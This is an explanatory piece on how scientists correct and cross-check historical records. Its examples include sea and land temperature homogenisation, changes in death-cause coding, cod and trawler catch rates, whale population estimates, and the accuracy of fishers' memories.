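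Bucket handling is still the leading explanation for the gap. In 1906 the US Weather Bureau instructed observers to keep the thermometer in the water sample on deck for at least three minutes before reading it, which gave the sample time to cool. Readings thought to be mainly American are more than 1 °C below the modern average for the same places, compared with about 0.5 °C for British ones. Each country's share of the readings changed quickly in these decades, and crews were also moving from wooden to canvas buckets. The usual corrections change gradually, so they can't capture such shifts. Sippel and colleagues conclude that a leftover error of a few tenths of a degree probably explains part of the gap.

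Correcting the error would barely change the estimate of total warming since the late nineteenth century, because the error falls between the two periods being compared. It would lower the estimate of warming from 1900 to 1940, leaving less to attribute to natural swings in the climate.

### When one record corrects another

If the land record is more reliable, researchers can use it to correct the sea record. Two recent datasets do this indirectly. COBE-SST3 adjusts night-time marine air temperatures towards land temperatures for 1890 to 1950, then uses them to correct the sea temperatures. DCENT uses a physical model to connect land and sea temperatures along the coasts. Each has a wartime anomaly of 0.06 °C, compared with 0.20 °C in ERSSTv6, which does not adjust towards land temperatures.

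A record adjusted to match another can no longer be an independent check on it. Chan, Kent and colleagues worked out the Kobe correction off East Asia from ships alone, so data from land stations could be used to confirm it. If they had tuned the sea temperatures to the stations, agreement would have shown only that the tuning worked. Similarly, Sippel and colleagues could find the cold period only because HadSST had not been matched to land temperatures.

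Using land data to adjust sea temperatures can also spread errors. Land stations have their own problems, such as growing cities, and an adjustment can carry these into the sea record. The two records would then agree because they share an error, and the spread between datasets, which researchers use as a guide to uncertainty, would be too small. Sandford and Rayner give this as a reason for keeping HadSST independent of land data, even though its wartime anomaly remains larger than those of COBE-SST3 and DCENT. They present their method as a complement to the others. Using land data may well be worthwhile for anyone who needs a single best estimate, provided that somebody also maintains a record that doesn't use them.

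### Finding breaks at weather stations

Staff at land stations move the thermometer, replace it or change the hour at which they read it, often without leaving a note. The US agency NOAA collects monthly temperatures from about 28,000 stations in its Global Historical Climatology Network, and searches for the resulting breaks in the records with a method that Menne and Williams published in 2009. The method works because neighbouring stations share most of their weather. A warm year raises readings at all of them, whereas a new thermometer affects readings at only one.

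Six years of average temperatures, in °C, from three imaginary stations illustrate the principle. Staff at station A moved the thermometer after the third year.

| Year | A | B | C | A − B | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
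| 5 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The break is hard to see in column A because the weather varies by about as much from year to year. Most of this variation cancels out in the differences. A falls by 0.5 °C relative to both B and C, while the difference between B and C stays the same on average, so the break must be at A.

Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2024), in *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880*, set out the test that the method applies to each series of differences. It first rescales the series to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then tries every possible place to cut the series in two and looks for the largest value of:

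T = y × z₁² + (n − y) × z₂²

In this formula, n is the length of the series, y is the number of values before the cut, and z₁ and z₂ are the means before and after it. In the example, T peaks after the third year at 5.4 for A − B and 6.0 for A − C, but never exceeds 1.8 for B − C. A break is accepted only if T is larger than it would usually be for random series of the same length. Real series are much longer than six values because they are monthly and often cover decades.

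The method then corrects the older readings to match the most recent ones. Lowering A's first three values by 0.5 °C turns an apparent cooling of 0.27 °C between the two halves into a warming of 0.23 °C, the same as at B and C. A break in a neighbour's record would distort this calculation, so the method estimates the dates of breaks at all stations before correcting any of them, according to NOAA's *Global Historical Climatology Network Monthly*.

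Comparing a station with its neighbours can't reveal a change that they all share. If a weather service fits new thermometer shelters across a country within a few years, the differences between stations may hardly change. Gradual warming from growing towns can cause a similar problem, and correcting a rural station against several urban ones may add some of their bias to its record.

NOAA reruns the method about once a day as new data arrive. O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records*, saved 3,689 of these updates over ten years and found that the breaks kept changing. In the current version of the network, 64 per cent of the breaks found at 847 European stations appeared in no more than a quarter of the runs. Only 19 per cent fell within a year of a documented event, such as a station move. Since the old readings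 stay the same between runs, a break that appears in some runs but not others is hard to defend as a real change at the station.

The 64 per cent figure can mislead because it gives a break that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared every day. At Cheb in the Czech Republic, 1,770 runs found 18 different breaks. Two of them appeared in every run, and one of these matched a documented change of instruments in 1955. Eleven of the 18 (61 per cent) were rare, with four appearing in at most 25 per cent of runs and seven in at most 5 per cent. Together, these eleven contributed at most 1.35 breaks to an average run (4 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.05), while the other seven contributed at least 3.25. Most of the breaks in an average day's dataset for Cheb were therefore the more stable ones, although the size of the total correction still varied by several tenths of a degree per century.

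Chan, Gebbie and Huybers provide the best available reply, though they did not study the daily reruns. They found that the original test would produce false breaks because it assumes that each month's difference between two stations is unrelated to the last, when an unusual month tends to follow another. In artificial data with 8,142 known breaks, strengthening this link from none to a high but plausible level raised false alarms from 573 to 1,972. They developed two improved methods and ran them with 100 combinations of settings. The number of breaks found worldwide ranged from about 49,000 to 81,000, but every combination increased the long-term warming trend, by 0.12 to 0.20 °C per century.

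They also compared the breaks with station histories, nearly all of them American. Documented moves coincided with detected breaks 15 percentage points more often than randomly chosen dates did, and documented instrument changes 11 points more often. This suggests the method detects real events, though most of its breaks match no surviving note. Corrections from the two improved methods typically differed by 0.02 °C for the global average in a given year, but by 0.26 °C for a single region. A researcher studying global warming can therefore rely on the corrected data with some confidence, but someone writing the climate history of one town should look for the station's own papers.

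### Counting the same deaths twice

A change in definitions can cause as large a break in a record as a change of thermometer. Countries sort deaths by cause using the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization revises from time to time. The United States switched from the ninth edition to the tenth starting with deaths in 1999. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,730 in 1999, a drop of 31 per cent.

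The National Center for Health Statistics, which compiles US death statistics, had prepared for this by taking most of the death certificates from 1996 and coding them under both editions. Statisticians call this double coding. Dividing the number of deaths assigned to a cause under the new edition by the number under the old one gives the comparability ratio. For every 1,000 deaths that the ninth edition placed under influenza and pneumonia, the tenth placed about 698 there:

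698 ÷ 1,000 = 0.698

Under the tenth edition's rules, coders more often treated pneumonia as the result of another disease on the certificate and counted the death under that disease. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives about 64,100 deaths, close to 63,730, so nearly all of the drop came from the new rules.

Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease moved the other way, almost doubling from 22,725 to 44,536. The ratio was about 1.55, partly because the tenth edition attributes to Alzheimer's some deaths that the ninth attributed to another form of dementia. Under the new definition, the 1998 figure would have been about 35,200, so the change of edition leaves a rise of roughly a quarter unexplained.

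A comparability ratio is an average for one year's deaths, so it becomes less reliable for distant years, when doctors filled in certificates differently, and it may not suit a particular age group. Double coding still has an advantage over searching for breaks, because it measures the effect of the change directly on the same cases.

Weather services can get the same advantage by running old and new instruments side by side. When Valentia Observatory in Ireland moved in 2001, parallel readings showed that the new site was 0.3 °C cooler. O'Neill and colleagues report that NOAA's method missed this break in all five updates checked in an earlier study. Parallel readings have to start before the old site closes, just as an office would have to start using its new system before it shut down the old one. The statisticians could sort the deaths of 1996 again afterwards because the agency had kept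 the causes of death as doctors wrote them on the certificates, rather than only the codes.

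## How can catch and market records show past fish numbers?

A fishing fleet is a crude instrument for counting fish, and its owners have changed it far more than weather services ever changed their thermometers. Fisheries scientists relate its catch to the number of fish with a short equation:

catch = catchability × effort × abundance

Effort is the amount of fishing, measured in units such as days at sea. Abundance is the number or weight of fish in the stock, and catchability is the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. If one boat catches a ten-thousandth of a stock of 1 million fish in a day, 200 boat-days of fishing will catch about 20,000 fish (0.0001 × 200 × 1,000,000).

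Landings alone can't show abundance, because a stock half the size can yield the same 20,000 fish if crews fish twice as hard. Crews also land less when regulations limit them, or when fuel is expensive and fish prices are low. Dividing catch by effort solves part of the problem. The result, catch per unit effort, equals abundance multiplied by catchability, the fraction of the stock caught by one unit of effort. It is therefore proportional to abundance as long as catchability stays the same.

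Catchability, the share of a stock caught by one day's fishing, rarely stays constant over decades. If better engines, nets and fish-finders raise it by 3 per cent a year, it doubles in about 24 years (1.03²⁴ ≈ 2.03). A fleet whose catch per day has held steady over that time is fishing a stock that has fallen by about half.

Catch rates can fail to show a decline in fish that swim in schools, even if the gear never changes. If a stock shrinks from 1,000 schools to 500 of the same size, a boat searching at random needs about twice as long to find one. But a crew that knows where the fish gather, or follows other boats, may fill its net nearly as fast as before. Records that include only the hours the net was in the water also leave out any extra time spent searching. Catch rates can then stay high until few schools remain.

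Catch rates can fall faster than the stock, for example when boats remove the easiest fish first. Polacheck (2006), in *Tuna longline catch rates in the Indian Ocean*, disputed a well-known claim, based on such catch rates, that industrial fishing had quickly removed 90 per cent of large ocean predators.

### Cod on the Scotian Shelf in 1852

Fishing gear changes much less over a few years than over longer periods. In *The history of ocean resources*, Rosenberg, Bolster and colleagues (2005) used the 1852 to 1859 logs of schooners from Beverly, Massachusetts. The schooners' crews fished for cod on the Scotian Shelf, a group of banks south of Nova Scotia, mostly with handlines over the ship's rail.

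The captains had little reason to falsify their catch records. Owners paid fishermen by the number of fish, merchants bought the catch by dried weight, and a federal subsidy depended on the size of the ship. Captains who met at sea also exchanged catch figures and wrote them down, so historians can check one log against another.

Between 1852 and 1859 the catch per day, for each ton of vessel, fell by more than half. The researchers used a depletion method to turn this fall into a number of fish. Suppose crews catch five fish an hour at first, and four after the fleet has removed 20 million fish. If the catch rate follows the stock, those 20 million were a fifth of it, and it began at 100 million. The full calculation has four steps:

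1. **Add up the catch.** The logs covered 236 Beverly vessels that fished only on the Shelf and 90 that spent part of the season there. The captains had also noted meeting 1,313 vessels from other ports. Rosenberg and colleagues assumed that three quarters of these fished the Shelf all season, each catching as much as a Beverly vessel.
2. **Discount older catches.** In the model, young fish gradually replace those the fleet removed. With a natural death rate of 20 per cent a year, a fish caught one year earlier counts as 0.8 of a missing fish, and one caught five years earlier as 0.33 (0.8⁵).
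3. **Fit the model to the catch rates.** The researchers looked for the starting number of fish that best explained how the catch rate fell as the discounted catch grew.
4. **Convert fish to tonnes.** They multiplied that number by the average live weight of a cod caught in 1852, which they had to work out from dried fish.

The estimate for 1852 was 1.26 million tonnes of cod. Modern assessments of a larger area put the total at less than 50,000 tonnes in the early 2000s, about 4 per cent of the 1852 figure. The 1852 estimate depends heavily on some assumptions and hardly at all on others.

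| Assumption | Cod in 1852 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| As published | 1.26 |
| Natural death rate of 30% instead of 20% | 0.95 |
| Young fish join 25% faster than adults die naturally | 0.93 |
| Young fish join 25% more slowly than adults die naturally | 1.94 |
| Part-time Beverly vessels left out | 1.26 (4,000 tonnes lower) |

Even the lowest of these figures is more than 18 times the modern one, so the evidence for a very large decline is much stronger than the evidence for any exact total. The catch of the other ports' vessels matters more than the table suggests, because doubling the whole catch in this model would double the estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues traced details of 571 of those vessels and found them similar in size to those in the Beverly fleet. They left out Nova Scotia's inshore boats, for which they knew of no comparable records, so the estimate is, if anything, too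 low.

Changes in gear, on the other hand, may have made the estimate of the starting stock too high. In 1852 a crew of eight on the Betsy & Eliza landed more than 1,000 cod in a day. In 1859 the captain of the Dorado set 1,000 hooks on long lines and caught 130. Effort is measured in days and tonnage, not hooks, so wherever crews added hooks, the stock had fallen further than the catch rate shows. A steeper fall for the same catch would imply a smaller starting stock. Most Beverly crews kept to handlines until the early 1860s, which limits this error.

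Late twentieth-century data on how much cod each part of the North Atlantic can support give a separate estimate of 1.15 million tonnes for the Shelf. This is good evidence for the 1852 estimate because it doesn't use the logs. In New England, many people in debates over cod management argued that stocks at 1980s levels would count as fully rebuilt. On and around the Scotian Shelf, cod peaked that decade at nearly 300,000 tonnes, about a quarter of the 1852 estimate.

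### British trawlers since 1889

A longer record needs an explicit correction for improvements in fishing boats. In *The effects of 118 years of industrial fishing*, Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts (2010) compiled landings of bottom-living fish in England and Wales from 1889 to 2007. The government began keeping these statistics after an 1885 inquiry had too few figures to determine whether trawlers were depleting the stocks.

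The researchers measured fishing power in "smack units", where one unit is the catching power of an 1880s sailing trawler. For each year, they multiplied the number of large trawlers by the estimated power of a typical one, then divided the landings by the result. Landings per unit of fishing power fell by 94 per cent overall, by 99 per cent for haddock and by 87 per cent for cod.

Total landings were a poor early sign of decline. They rose during the 1890s, even though the biologist Walter Garstang calculated that landings per unit of fishing power had dropped by about 39 per cent. This measure recovered between the world wars, largely because the fleet had moved to little-fished grounds in the Arctic and off West Africa. It began to fall sharply in 1957, a decade before total landings collapsed.

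The result depends on the accuracy of the fishing power estimates. These are for a trawler fishing for cod, although the index also covers plaice and halibut, and the researchers had to interpolate for years without estimates. If the figure for modern boats were double the true value, the decline would be 88 per cent instead of 94. As a check, Thurstan and colleagues compared the index with landings per 100 hours of trawling from 1924 to 1982, and the two matched closely. But they had also corrected the hourly figures for changes in fishing power, so the match is weak evidence that those corrections were right.

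Quotas distorted the index from 1983. Between then and 2007 it fell by only 5 per cent, while direct estimates of the stocks of seven important species around the United Kingdom fell by 43 per cent. Using the stock estimates for those years would raise the estimated total decline since 1889 to about 97 per cent.

Most of the decline had therefore happened before the period European managers were considering. In 2009 the European Commission judged 88 per cent of monitored stocks to be overfished, using data that went back 20 to 40 years. Targets for marine protected areas have the same limit because they often rest on recent ecological data, according to *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*.

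### Trophies, prices and menus

Where nobody kept catch statistics, photographs can show what people caught. In Key West, Florida, charter-boat crews hung the day's largest fish on a board at the dock, and a professional photographer took pictures of them. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 865 fish caught by two companies' customers in pictures from 1956 to 1985, and 410 more caught by the same companies' customers in 2007. The boards had stayed the same size, so they provided a scale for measuring the fish. The boat's name gave an approximate period for undated pictures.

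The average trophy shrank from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. Most kinds of fish had not become significantly smaller, but customers were catching different kinds. In the late 1950s large groupers made up 66 per cent of the weight on the boards, and in 2007 small snappers made up 72 per cent of the fish. Part of the change is due to fishing bans introduced in the 1990s on goliath and Nassau groupers, two of the largest species that customers used to catch. However, the decline in average size remained significant when McClenachan left out all species with current restrictions. Sharks did shrink, from an average of 195 cm to 91 cm, although the samples had only 16 and 12 animals.

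The pictures show the best fish of the day, so they don't measure how many fish lived on the reef. Early ones often include piles of smaller fish under the board, which McClenachan didn't count. The modern pictures were all taken in January and August. August fish tend to be smaller, but only 45 of the 410 fish were from August. The reef was no longer untouched by the 1950s, since commercial crews had been catching large groupers there since at least the 1880s.

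Many of the pictures also show the price of a trip. In 2007 dollars, it stayed between $40 and $48 a day for half a century, while the average trophy lost 88 per cent of its weight. The number of passengers per trip didn't fall either, at least after 1982. A historian with only the price lists would have seen little sign of a change in the fish.

Restaurant menus and market price lists need the same caution. A fish may vanish from menus because it has become scarce, because diners have lost interest or because a cheaper one has arrived by rail. Its price also depends on wages and the price of other food. These records are better evidence of which species people could buy, and when, than of how many fish were in the sea.

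### The fish that nobody reported

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the national landings that governments report. These figures leave out fish thrown back at sea and often miss what families catch to eat. *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported* (Pauly and Zeller, 2016) describes how the Sea Around Us, a research group at the University of British Columbia, estimated the missing catch for every maritime country from 1950 to 2010.

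The group starts with the official figures and asks local experts which kinds of fishing those figures omit. It then looks for any year in which somebody measured the missing catch or something related to it, such as seafood consumption or the number of boats. These years serve as anchor points. For family fishing, the group calculates the catch per person in each anchor year and uses population figures to estimate the catch in the years between. For commercial fishing, it usually draws a straight line between the anchor points.

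Pauly and Zeller argue that missing catch data soon get treated as zero, which is a bad estimate for a fishery known to exist. Filling the gaps raised the estimated peak catch, in 1996, from 86 to 130 million tonnes. After that year, the reconstructed catch fell by 1.22 million tonnes a year, compared with 0.38 million in the official figures. One reason for the difference is that some countries had gradually begun to include small-scale catches in their reports, which partly hid the fall in industrial catches.

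The uncertainty is hard to judge because the people who made each reconstruction scored the quality of their own data on a four-step scale, and the group converted each score into a percentage range. The ranges reflect expert opinion rather than repeated measurement. Interpolation also smooths the results, so a short collapse between two anchor points would disappear unless somebody knew of a war or hurricane that had caused it. But the official figures are estimates too, and governments seldom publish any uncertainty for them. After reconstructions of their catches, Mauritania and Guinea-Bissau began setting up national data collection for recreational fishing.

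### Pauly against Hilborn and Branch

Even a better estimate of the catch does not directly measure the stock, and researchers have argued for years over how far catches can indicate stock size. According to Kleisner (2012), a 1984 FAO report proposed that a fishery usually passes through growth, full exploitation, overexploitation and collapse. Scientists later used this idea to develop "stock-status plots", which sort stocks into such phases by comparing each year's catch with the highest on record. A stock typically counts as collapsed once its catch has dropped below a tenth of its peak, even if a strict quota caused the drop.

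In 2013 *Nature* printed opposing articles by Daniel Pauly and by Ray Hilborn and Trevor Branch. The University of Washington, which employs Hilborn and Branch, quotes both sides in its account, *Using amount of fish caught as measure of fisheries health is misleading* (2013). Branch said that the catch plots were right only a third of the time. He and Hilborn wanted scientists to judge each fishery with a stock assessment, which combines catches with research surveys, catch rates and the ages and sizes of the fish. Branch (2011) put the share of assessed stocks that had collapsed at 8 to 14 per cent, a healthier picture than the plots had led many people to expect.

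Pauly replied that 80 per cent of maritime countries have only catch data, and that researchers there should use them, "at least tentatively". Hilborn and Branch pointed to public assessments covering 40 per cent of the world's catch. Both figures can be true, because the assessments come mostly from rich countries with large fisheries. The assessed stocks therefore represent the rest poorly, and the rest may be in worse condition.

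They also disagreed about cost. Pauly estimated that assessing one stock costs anywhere from $50,000 to millions of dollars. Hilborn and Branch thought $20 million over ten years would pay for compiling data on six to eight fisheries in each of 40 more countries, or about $62,500 to $83,000 per fishery, which is near the bottom of Pauly's range. Pauly also feared that if poor governments were told that catch data were of little use, they would stop collecting them and would not pay for assessments either.

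Hilborn and Branch have the stronger argument about method, since the equation at the start of this section has two unknowns besides abundance. Pauly's warning about the records is also sound, because without a catch series, later scientists couldn't attempt the calculation that Rosenberg and colleagues made for cod.

Researchers disagreed again over what the decline in reconstructed catches means. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Do “Catch Reconstructions” really Implicate Overfishing?*, Pauly blames the decline on countries exhausting one fishery after another, while Michel Kaiser of Bangor University objects that catch and stock status are different measurements. Quotas alone don't seem to explain the decline, because when Pauly and Zeller left out the United States, north-western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, where quotas are most common, the catch elsewhere still fell by about 1 million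 tonnes a year.

### Whaling records against whale genes

Researchers can estimate how many whales lived before whaling by adding up the recorded kills and finding the starting population that could have survived them and grown to the numbers counted today. They must correct for lost or false records and, as *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* describes, for whales that crews struck but failed to land. Older catch-based studies put the North Atlantic humpback population before whaling at about 20,000. Researchers can compare such estimates with ones from a different kind of evidence.

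Roman and Palumbi (2003), in *Whales Before Whaling in the North Atlantic*, arrived at 240,000 from DNA. Large populations keep more genetic variety than small ones, because fewer variants die out by chance. For DNA that whales inherit only from their mothers, the relation is:

genetic diversity = 2 × breeding females × mutation rate per generation

They measured a diversity of 0.0216 in 188 whales. The middle of their range for the mutation rate was 1.75 × 10⁻⁸ per DNA letter per year, and a generation lasted about 18 years, so the rate per generation was about 3.15 × 10⁻⁷:

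0.0216 ÷ (2 × 3.15 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 34,000 breeding females

Multiplying the number of breeding females by about seven, to include males, non-breeding adults and young, gives a total of 240,000 whales. The 95 per cent range was 156,000 to 401,000, far above the whalers' figure. Roman and Palumbi noted that the two estimates might describe different times, since genetic diversity reflects numbers over many thousands of years. They would have had to assume generations of more than 45 years and a mutation rate nearly four times as high to bring their estimate down to 20,000.

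That rate came from fossils, which show roughly when whale species separated. Twenty years later, Suárez-Menéndez (2023), in *Wild pedigrees inform mutation rates and historic abundance in baleen whales*, reported rates measured in living families. The team had skin samples from decades of fieldwork and records of which humpback mothers had which calves. Suárez-Menéndez explains in *Size does not matter* that the rate for maternal DNA was more than ten times the older estimates. A rate ten times higher would cut the estimate of 240,000 to 24,000. According to Fransen (2023), in *Mutation rates in whales are much higher than previously reported*, the team started from a later genetic estimate of 150,000 and calculated about 20,000.

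The whaling records were about right, at least for this population. The correction is convincing because the new mutation rate does not depend on those records.

The newest estimate is less independent. *Humpback whale genomes reflect the increased efficiency of commercial whaling* (Furni, Bérubé and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there were 25,184 humpbacks in the North Atlantic around 1600. It uses a different genetic signal, the way neighbouring stretches of DNA stay together over generations. The researchers set the dates by matching a sharp fall in the Southern Ocean population to the start of industrial whaling there, so some of the agreement in timing comes from the method. The total also assumes four living whales for each one in the "effective" population estimated from the genes. With three it would be about 18,900, and with six about 37,800. The published range of 24,616 to 25,732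 doesn't include this uncertainty.

The gap between catch-based and genetic estimates may remain for other whales. *An integrated approach to historical population assessment of the great whales* cites estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 southern right whales from catches and 202,000 to 370,500 from genes, but it predates the family-based rates. Separate populations within the species may also have inflated the genetic estimate.

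The choice of estimate could decide whether whaling is allowed. Roman and Palumbi cite an International Whaling Commission rule against catching whales from stocks below 54 per cent of the number the sea can support. The latest North Atlantic count that Furni and colleagues cite, from 1992 and 1993, was 10,752 humpbacks. If the number before whaling is taken as the number the sea can support, the stock was at about 4 per cent of that level by Roman and Palumbi's estimate, 43 per cent by the 2025 estimate and 54 per cent by the 2023 estimate.

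## How far can memories of the past be trusted?

Where nobody kept catch records, people who worked on the water may still remember what lived in it. Ecologists use the term local ecological knowledge for what people learn about animals, plants and places by living and working among them. Researchers collect much of it through oral history, interviews in which people describe what they saw themselves. Oral traditions describe events that nobody now alive witnessed. *The Missing Link Between Local Knowledge and Fisheries Management*, which summarises a review of 102 studies, reports that researchers have used fishers' observations to reconstruct conditions 50 to 80 years ago.

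### What old and young fishers remember

In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. Compared with young fishers, old fishers named five times as many species that had once been plentiful and were now depleted, and four times as many depleted fishing grounds. They also reported catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, on their best day ever. Few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

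A fisher's best catch is an imperfect measure of the stock because it tends to grow with the length of a career, even if the stock never changes. Suppose an older fisher has worked ten times as many days as a younger one, with the same odds each day. The older fisher then has a 10 in 11 chance of having the larger best catch. Longer careers could therefore explain why older fishers usually hold the record, but they are unlikely to explain a difference close to 25-fold.

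In 2008 researchers asked 599 people in 27 fishing communities along the middle and lower Yangtze whether they had heard of the baiji, a river dolphin that was probably already extinct, and the Yangtze paddlefish, which could grow to seven metres. Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010), in *Rapidly shifting baselines in Yangtze fishing communities*, report that more than 70 per cent of those under 40, and of those who had started fishing after 1995, had not heard of the paddlefish.

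The interviewers had shown photographs and used local names, so differences in vocabulary are unlikely to explain this. In Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010), Turvey recalls old fishermen describing how baiji tasted while men of 30 or 40, sitting a couple of metres away, had no idea what the animals were. Fishers of every age knew that the river had deteriorated, so people can evidently know that a place has declined without knowing which animals it has lost.

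### Who is wrong about the past?

Older and younger people's accounts of the past can differ for several reasons. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two kinds of forgetting. Generational amnesia, the kind behind shifting baseline syndrome, occurs when older people's knowledge does not reach younger people. In personal amnesia, a person's memory changes, and they come to believe that things were always much as they are now. *Setting the Record Straight*, by Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues, adds a third possibility, memory illusion, in which a few extreme events distort someone's overall memory of the past and make a decline look worse than it was.

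Interviews alone cannot distinguish a lowered baseline from an exaggerated memory. At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73 per cent of the older beach-seine fishermen recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. If the shark used to be common, the beginners have a lowered baseline, but if it was always scarce, the older men have exaggerated, and the interview answers would be the same in either case. Similarly, a person who remembers no change may have forgotten one, or there may have been none.

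Showing either kind of amnesia therefore requires independent data on what happened. Papworth and colleagues compared British people's views of bird populations with 20 years of survey data, and found that older people were better at naming which species had been most common in the past. A later online survey, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked the British public about ten bird species. Older participants were more likely to know how house sparrows and tree pipits were declining, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020). A few participants judged present numbers well but remembered no change, which suggests personal amnesia.

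Not every test has found an effect. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* reports that people's experience made no significant difference to how abundant they thought species were or should be. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, but the researchers calculated that any effect they missed would be too small to matter much in practice. This result is a reason to be cautious about the many age gaps that Soga and Gaston counted.

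### Memories against logbooks

Thurstan and colleagues checked fishers' memories against written catch logs, which is an unusually direct test. They interviewed about 250 fishers in Queensland, Australia, and asked for a good, a typical and a poor day's catch in different periods of their careers. They asked whether the fishers had kept records only at the end, so nobody could look up the answers first. They could compare the answers with logs for 74 fishers, the oldest dating from 1964.

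On average, a remembered good catch was larger than 89 per cent of the catches in the same fisher's log for those years, and a poor catch was larger than 18 per cent of them. Neither figure drifted significantly as memories got older. Typical catches were less reliable. For the past year, fishers put them 10.8 per cent above the mean in the log, and the excess grew by 0.65 percentage points for each year that had passed. A typical catch from 30 years ago would therefore come out about 30 per cent too high:

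10.8 + (30 × 0.65) = 30.3

Fishers inflate old catches more than recent ones, so comparing the two overstates a decline. The following results apply the Queensland averages to a 30-year gap.

| Real fall in the typical catch | Fall that fishers would report |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 91% |

Memory error could explain most of a modest reported decline, but not a reported collapse. The error may be larger than these figures, since many logs leave out days when the crew caught nothing. In the 16 logs that included such days, counting them raised the overestimate by a further 12 per cent.

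By contrast, Castello, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Local knowledge reconstructs historical resource use*, concluded that fishers' memories of typical catches are a better guide to the past than their memories of good or poor ones. They interviewed 396 fishers in Brazil, in fisheries where trained staff had recorded catches from more than 640,000 trips. Individual answers about typical catches missed the fishery's average for the year by a median of 34.5 per cent. But some were too high and others too low, so the median difference, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, was only −4.9 per cent.

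The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured accuracy differently. Castello and colleagues compared all the answers with the average for the whole fishery, which a good catch ought to exceed. Thurstan and colleagues checked where a good catch ranked in the fisher's own log, where many different answers would rank near the top. Memories of good and poor catches can show the range that fishers experienced, while memories of typical catches are more useful for estimating an average. Both studies found that remembered catches grow with time. The Brazilian study also found that older people gave lower figures, which would offset some of this growth.

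Interviews can also show the right trend even when they misjudge the level. *Comparing fisher interviews, logbooks, and catch landings estimates of extraction rates* (O'Donnell, Molloy and Vincent, 2012) examined seahorse fishing in the Philippines from 1996 to 2007. Fishers greatly overstated their typical catch per unit effort, but interviews, logbooks and observed landings all showed no trend over time. Individual fishers' recollections of particular years were unrelated to the landings estimates for the same fishers and years, so the interviews would have been useless for judging individuals.

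Averaging many answers helps only if people err in different directions. If 100 fishers are each off by about 35 per cent at random, their average will be off by about 3.5 per cent (35 ÷ √100). If they all exaggerate by 20 per cent, the average will still be 20 per cent too high. According to *An approach to assess data-less small-scale fisheries*, a whole community might err in the same direction because fishers hope to qualify for subsidies, or because they share a story about the past, for example that an oil spill ruined the fishery.

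### Asking better questions

People often remember an event but misplace it in time. Thurstan and colleagues therefore began by asking when each fisher had started work, bought a new boat or adopted new equipment, and when new regulations had affected their fishing. They built a personal timeline from these dates so they could ask about catches around the time of a particular boat instead of "the 1980s". *Reconstructing historical catch trends of threatened sharks and rays* concentrated on the start of a fisher's career and the present, the moments people are likely to recall best.

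In Thailand, fishers who gave their catch per haul or per day produced higher annual estimates than those who answered for longer periods, according to *Reporting time period matters*, possibly because scaling up a remembered day's catch to a year overlooks the bad days. Words such as "good" and "poor" also need defining. Some catches that Queensland fishers called "poor" were in the upper half of the catches in their own logs, and Thurstan and colleagues suggest telling people that "poor" means the lowest tenth.

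Asking for a single best catch avoids some of this vagueness. *Six decades of fishery change inferred from fishers' recollections* used 136 South Florida fishers' memories of their best days to reconstruct 60 years of change in bonefish, a popular sport fish. Encounter rates peaked in the late 1980s and 1990s, then fell by about 40 per cent. The trend closely matched separate records from fishing tournaments. Dating each best catch also eases the problem of unequal careers, because researchers can compare catches by year instead of by the fisher's age. Jones (2026) has since turned the approach into a standard procedure in the *Best Catch Assessment (BECAA) Handbook*.

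Objects can make interviews less dependent on memory. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) describes how interviewers on the island of Maio brought a tape measure for estimating the size of fish and a guide for identifying them. On the Yangtze, interviewers required anyone who reported a sighting from the mid-1990s or later to describe the animal, and accepted it as a baiji only if the description included a distinctive feature such as its white colour or long beak. They interviewed only one member of each fishing family, since relatives who work on the same boat may share the same memories.

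### Stories older than any witness

Researchers can sometimes check an oral tradition against physical evidence, even though they can't question the original witnesses. In 1964 Louis Nookmis, a chief of the Huu-ay-aht First Nation on Vancouver Island, described a night when the land shook and a great wave destroyed the community at Pachena Bay. Geologists recognised only in the 1980s that the fault off this coast produces very large earthquakes. They then used drowned trees and Japanese records of a tsunami to date the last one to the evening of 26 January 1700. Nookmis told the story before these discoveries, so it can't have been based on them. His account matches their findings on the place, the kind of disaster and the time of day, although it does not give a calendar year.

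Much older memories are harder to test. In 2016 Patrick Nunn and Nicholas Reid published Aboriginal stories from 21 places around the Australian coast that tell of the sea covering land. The sea reached roughly its present level about 7,000 years ago, so stories that preserve a memory of its rise must be at least that old. But someone looking at an island just offshore could have worked out that it was once part of the mainland. A story is better evidence if it includes details that nobody could have inferred from the present landscape.

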